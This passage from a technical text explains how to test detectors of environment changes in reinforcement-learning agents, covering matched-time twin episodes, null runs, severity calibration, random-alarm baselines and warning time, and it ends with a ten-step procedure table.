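A plain detection rate ranks A far ahead of B, but an alarm from A says nothing about whether the change matters. The chance was 5 per cent before the alarm and is still 5 per cent after it. An alarm from B roughly triples the chance. In general,

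$$\frac{P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{nuisance} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{relevant})}{P(\text{nuisance})} \times \frac{h_{\text{rel}}}{h_{\text{nui}}}$$

where $h_{\text{rel}}$ and $h_{\text{nui}}$ are the shares of each kind that the detector flags. The last ratio is 1 for A and 3.5 for B. It does not depend on how common each kind of change is, whereas the share of useful alarms does. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, 78 per cent of B's alarms would concern a reward-relevant change. Testers should therefore publish both alarm rates, so that operators can work out the result for their own mix of changes.

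A catches ten more harmful changes than B but raises 665 more nuisance alarms, so A is the better choice only if missing a harmful change is more than 66.5 times as bad as answering a nuisance alarm.

These figures also leave out unchanged episodes. If only one episode in a hundred contains a change, the 1,000 changes come with 99,000 unchanged episodes. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on those episodes adds 990 alarms to each detector's total. The useful share then falls to 2.4 per cent for A and 2.9 per cent for B, which removes most of B's advantage. Selectivity therefore matters most once the false-alarm rate on unchanged episodes is very low.

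### Comparing the same steps of a twin episode

Detector scores often rise during an episode even if nothing changes, because learned models tend to make larger errors late in an episode or when a robot touches something. In an extreme case, a detector's score is just the step number. If a fault begins at step 167, every score after the fault is higher than every score before it, so comparing the two sets gives an AUROC of 1. The unchanged twin episode, run from the same seed, has the same scores at the same steps, so comparing the two episodes gives an AUROC of 0.5.

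When Mittag and colleagues applied matched-time scoring in OOD-RL-Bench, the AUROC of Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.90 to 0.54, and that of PEDM fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

They also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the AUROC that a detector reaches on unchanged episodes:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{null}} + 0.5$$

with the result limited to between 0 and 1. They treat it as a diagnostic, not a replacement for AUROC. One reason for caution is that it can penalise a good detector. Lyapunov divergence reaches 0.812 on unchanged episodes, so even perfect detection would give it an adjusted score of only 0.688. Matched-time scoring has no such ceiling.

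Twins that share a seed may still diverge after a live fault. For example, a stuck engine carries a lander to positions its twin never visits, and a detector of unusual positions will respond to them. Mittag and colleagues deliberately count such consequences as part of the effect. In a test of selectivity, counting them could favour detectors that respond only after the agent has made a mistake, because harmful changes are more likely to take the agent somewhere new.

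Moving the goal also makes episodes harder to compare, because it can change their length. In the corridor, the unchanged episode ends on the third step, while the episode with the goal in cell 1 continues to the twentieth, so its later steps have no matching steps in the unchanged episode. The tester should score the steps both episodes share and report later alarms separately, since a detector that responds only when an episode runs too long may still be useful.

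### Null runs

In a null run, the tester labels the later steps of unchanged episodes as "changed" and scores the detector as usual. Any reliable separation between early and late steps is an artefact. In the study that introduced ACTI, the detector based on forward and backward predictions, Mittag and colleagues found that eight of fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, falsely detected changes in null runs. A good detector can therefore fail this check, and if it does, the tester cannot trust a comparison between early and late steps.

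They also ran the code for adding faults with the severity set to zero and confirmed that it reproduced the unchanged episodes exactly. The equivalent check in CoinRun is to "move" the coin to its original position. If the resulting level differs from the original, the code has altered something else, such as the layout.

Mittag and colleagues also tested whether matched-time separation could be due to chance. They divided each pair of episodes into blocks of 25 steps and swapped the labels "changed" and "unchanged" in randomly chosen blocks. Swapping whole blocks preserves the similarity between neighbouring scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the real AUROC with those from the swapped labels. All fifteen detectors passed, so each responded to the faults to some extent. To test selectivity, a tester could similarly swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless" within matched pairs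 of levels.

### Setting severity without looking at the detectors

A tester who tries several severities and keeps those where a favoured detector does well will overstate its performance. For the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues set all severities before testing any detector. They ran a pilot policy from 20 starting seeds and measured how much each fault altered the data, for example by the average difference in state from the unchanged twin. They then chose five severities for each fault, which produced about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its largest possible effect in each environment.

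This procedure excluded 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment because a higher setting produced a smaller effect, the fault did not have five distinct levels of effect, or the simulation became unstable.

Their levels measure how much the data is altered, not how much reward is lost, so the strongest level of a fault could be harmless. The four-cell design needs both measurements. Before looking at detector scores, a tester would assign each change to a row by its visible size and to a column by its regret. A pilot policy can help set the visible sizes, but each policy in the test needs its own regret labels.

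### Several policies

Testing one policy on 1,000 levels gives precise information about that policy but little about others. Agents trained from different random seeds may learn different features, so a detector that uses those features may work for only some agents. The ACTI study therefore treated each of its ten policies per environment as one observation, regardless of how many episodes the policy played.

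Suppose a detector's selectivity varies between policies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten policies, the standard error of the average is at least 3.2 points, however many levels are tested. A simple test is to count the policies for which the detector favours reward-relevant changes. If the detector had no real preference and each policy were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance of all ten favouring reward-relevant changes.

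### Random alarms as a baseline

On the moved-coin levels, asking for help at random worked better than using the policy's own uncertainty to decide when to ask. Every test should therefore compare the detector with random alarms raised at the same rate.

The ACTI study has no such baseline, but a rough one can be calculated. Nearly all its detectors had thresholds that flagged about 5 per cent of unchanged steps. If alarms occurred independently at random at that rate, the first would come about 20 steps after a change on average. ACTI and PEDM were faster than this, but ten of the fifteen detectors were slower.

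This does not show that those ten were worse than chance. A detector's false alarms tend to cluster, so many unchanged episodes may have none, whereas independent random alarms at 5 per cent per step would occur in almost every long episode. A fairer baseline takes the detector's alarms from one unchanged episode and applies them at the same steps of an unrelated changed episode. This keeps the false-alarm rate and the clustering but removes any information about the change.

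Random alarms can also appear selective if harmful changes make episodes longer. Suppose a CoinRun level normally takes 200 steps, but an agent that misses the coin stays at the wall until step 1,000. A detector that raises alarms at random on 0.1 per cent of steps would raise at least one in 18 per cent of the normal episodes and 63 per cent of the failed ones. The ratio is 3.5, the same as for detector B. The tester can prevent this by counting alarms over the same number of steps in both kinds of episode.

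### Timing from the first wrong action

Both studies by Mittag and colleagues measure delay from the start of the fault. For an operator who wants to prevent a loss, it matters more whether the alarm comes before the first wrong action. In the notation used for regret, this is the first step at which the agent's action has a positive gap:

$$t_w = \min\{t : \Delta_{M'}(s_t, a_t) > 0\}$$

If the alarm comes at step $t_a$, before the agent acts, the warning time is $t_w - t_a$. A negative value means the alarm was late. As with regret, the tester should allow trained networks a small tolerance.

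To estimate $t_w$ in a large game, a tester can save the simulator's state at each step and let a better policy finish the episode from there. The first clear drop in the total return marks the first action that lost reward. In the corridor with the goal moved to cell 1, the total return would be 7 if a perfect policy took over at the start, 5 after one wrong step and 3 after two.

The same method shows how long an alarm remains useful. The corridor agent goes wrong on its first step, but a backup that takes over before step 15 can still reach the goal, so a transition detector's alarm after four wrong moves is still in time. Testers should report both the share of harmful changes that the detector flags before the first wrong action and the share it flags while a backup can still recover most of the reward.

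Nuisance changes have no wrong action to set a cutoff for counting alarms, so a tester can pair each harmful level with a harmless one from the same row and use the harmful level's cutoff for both. If the agent's first wrong action in the harmful level comes at step 75, only alarms at or before step 75 count in either level. This cutoff also removes the advantage of detectors that respond to the consequences of a mistake.

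### The procedure in order

| Step | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1. Train several policies from different seeds. | The preference disappears or reverses with a new policy. |
| 2. Make matched copies of each level and set visible sizes without using detector scores. | A copy with the change switched off differs from the original, or a detector's lead vanishes at nearby severities. |
| 3. Run every policy in every copy and label each one by regret. | An agent earns nearly the best possible return in levels labelled harmful. |
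| 4. Fit the detectors and set thresholds on separate unchanged episodes. | Alarms on new unchanged episodes are far more frequent than planned. |
| 5. Do a null run. | Unchanged episodes give an AUROC reliably above or below 0.5. |
| 6. Score each changed episode against the same steps of its twin. | AUROC is much higher when the comparison uses earlier steps instead. |
| 7. Compare harmful with harmless changes of the same visible size. | The preference reverses when the harmless changes are the larger ones. |
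| 8. Add random alarms at the same rate and over the same number of steps. | Random alarms also appear selective. |
| 9. Measure warning time from the first wrong action. | Delays look short, but a backup controller that takes over at the alarm saves little reward. |
| 10. Publish the alarm rate for each cell and for unchanged episodes. | The share of useful alarms falls sharply when harmful changes are as rare as in actual use. |
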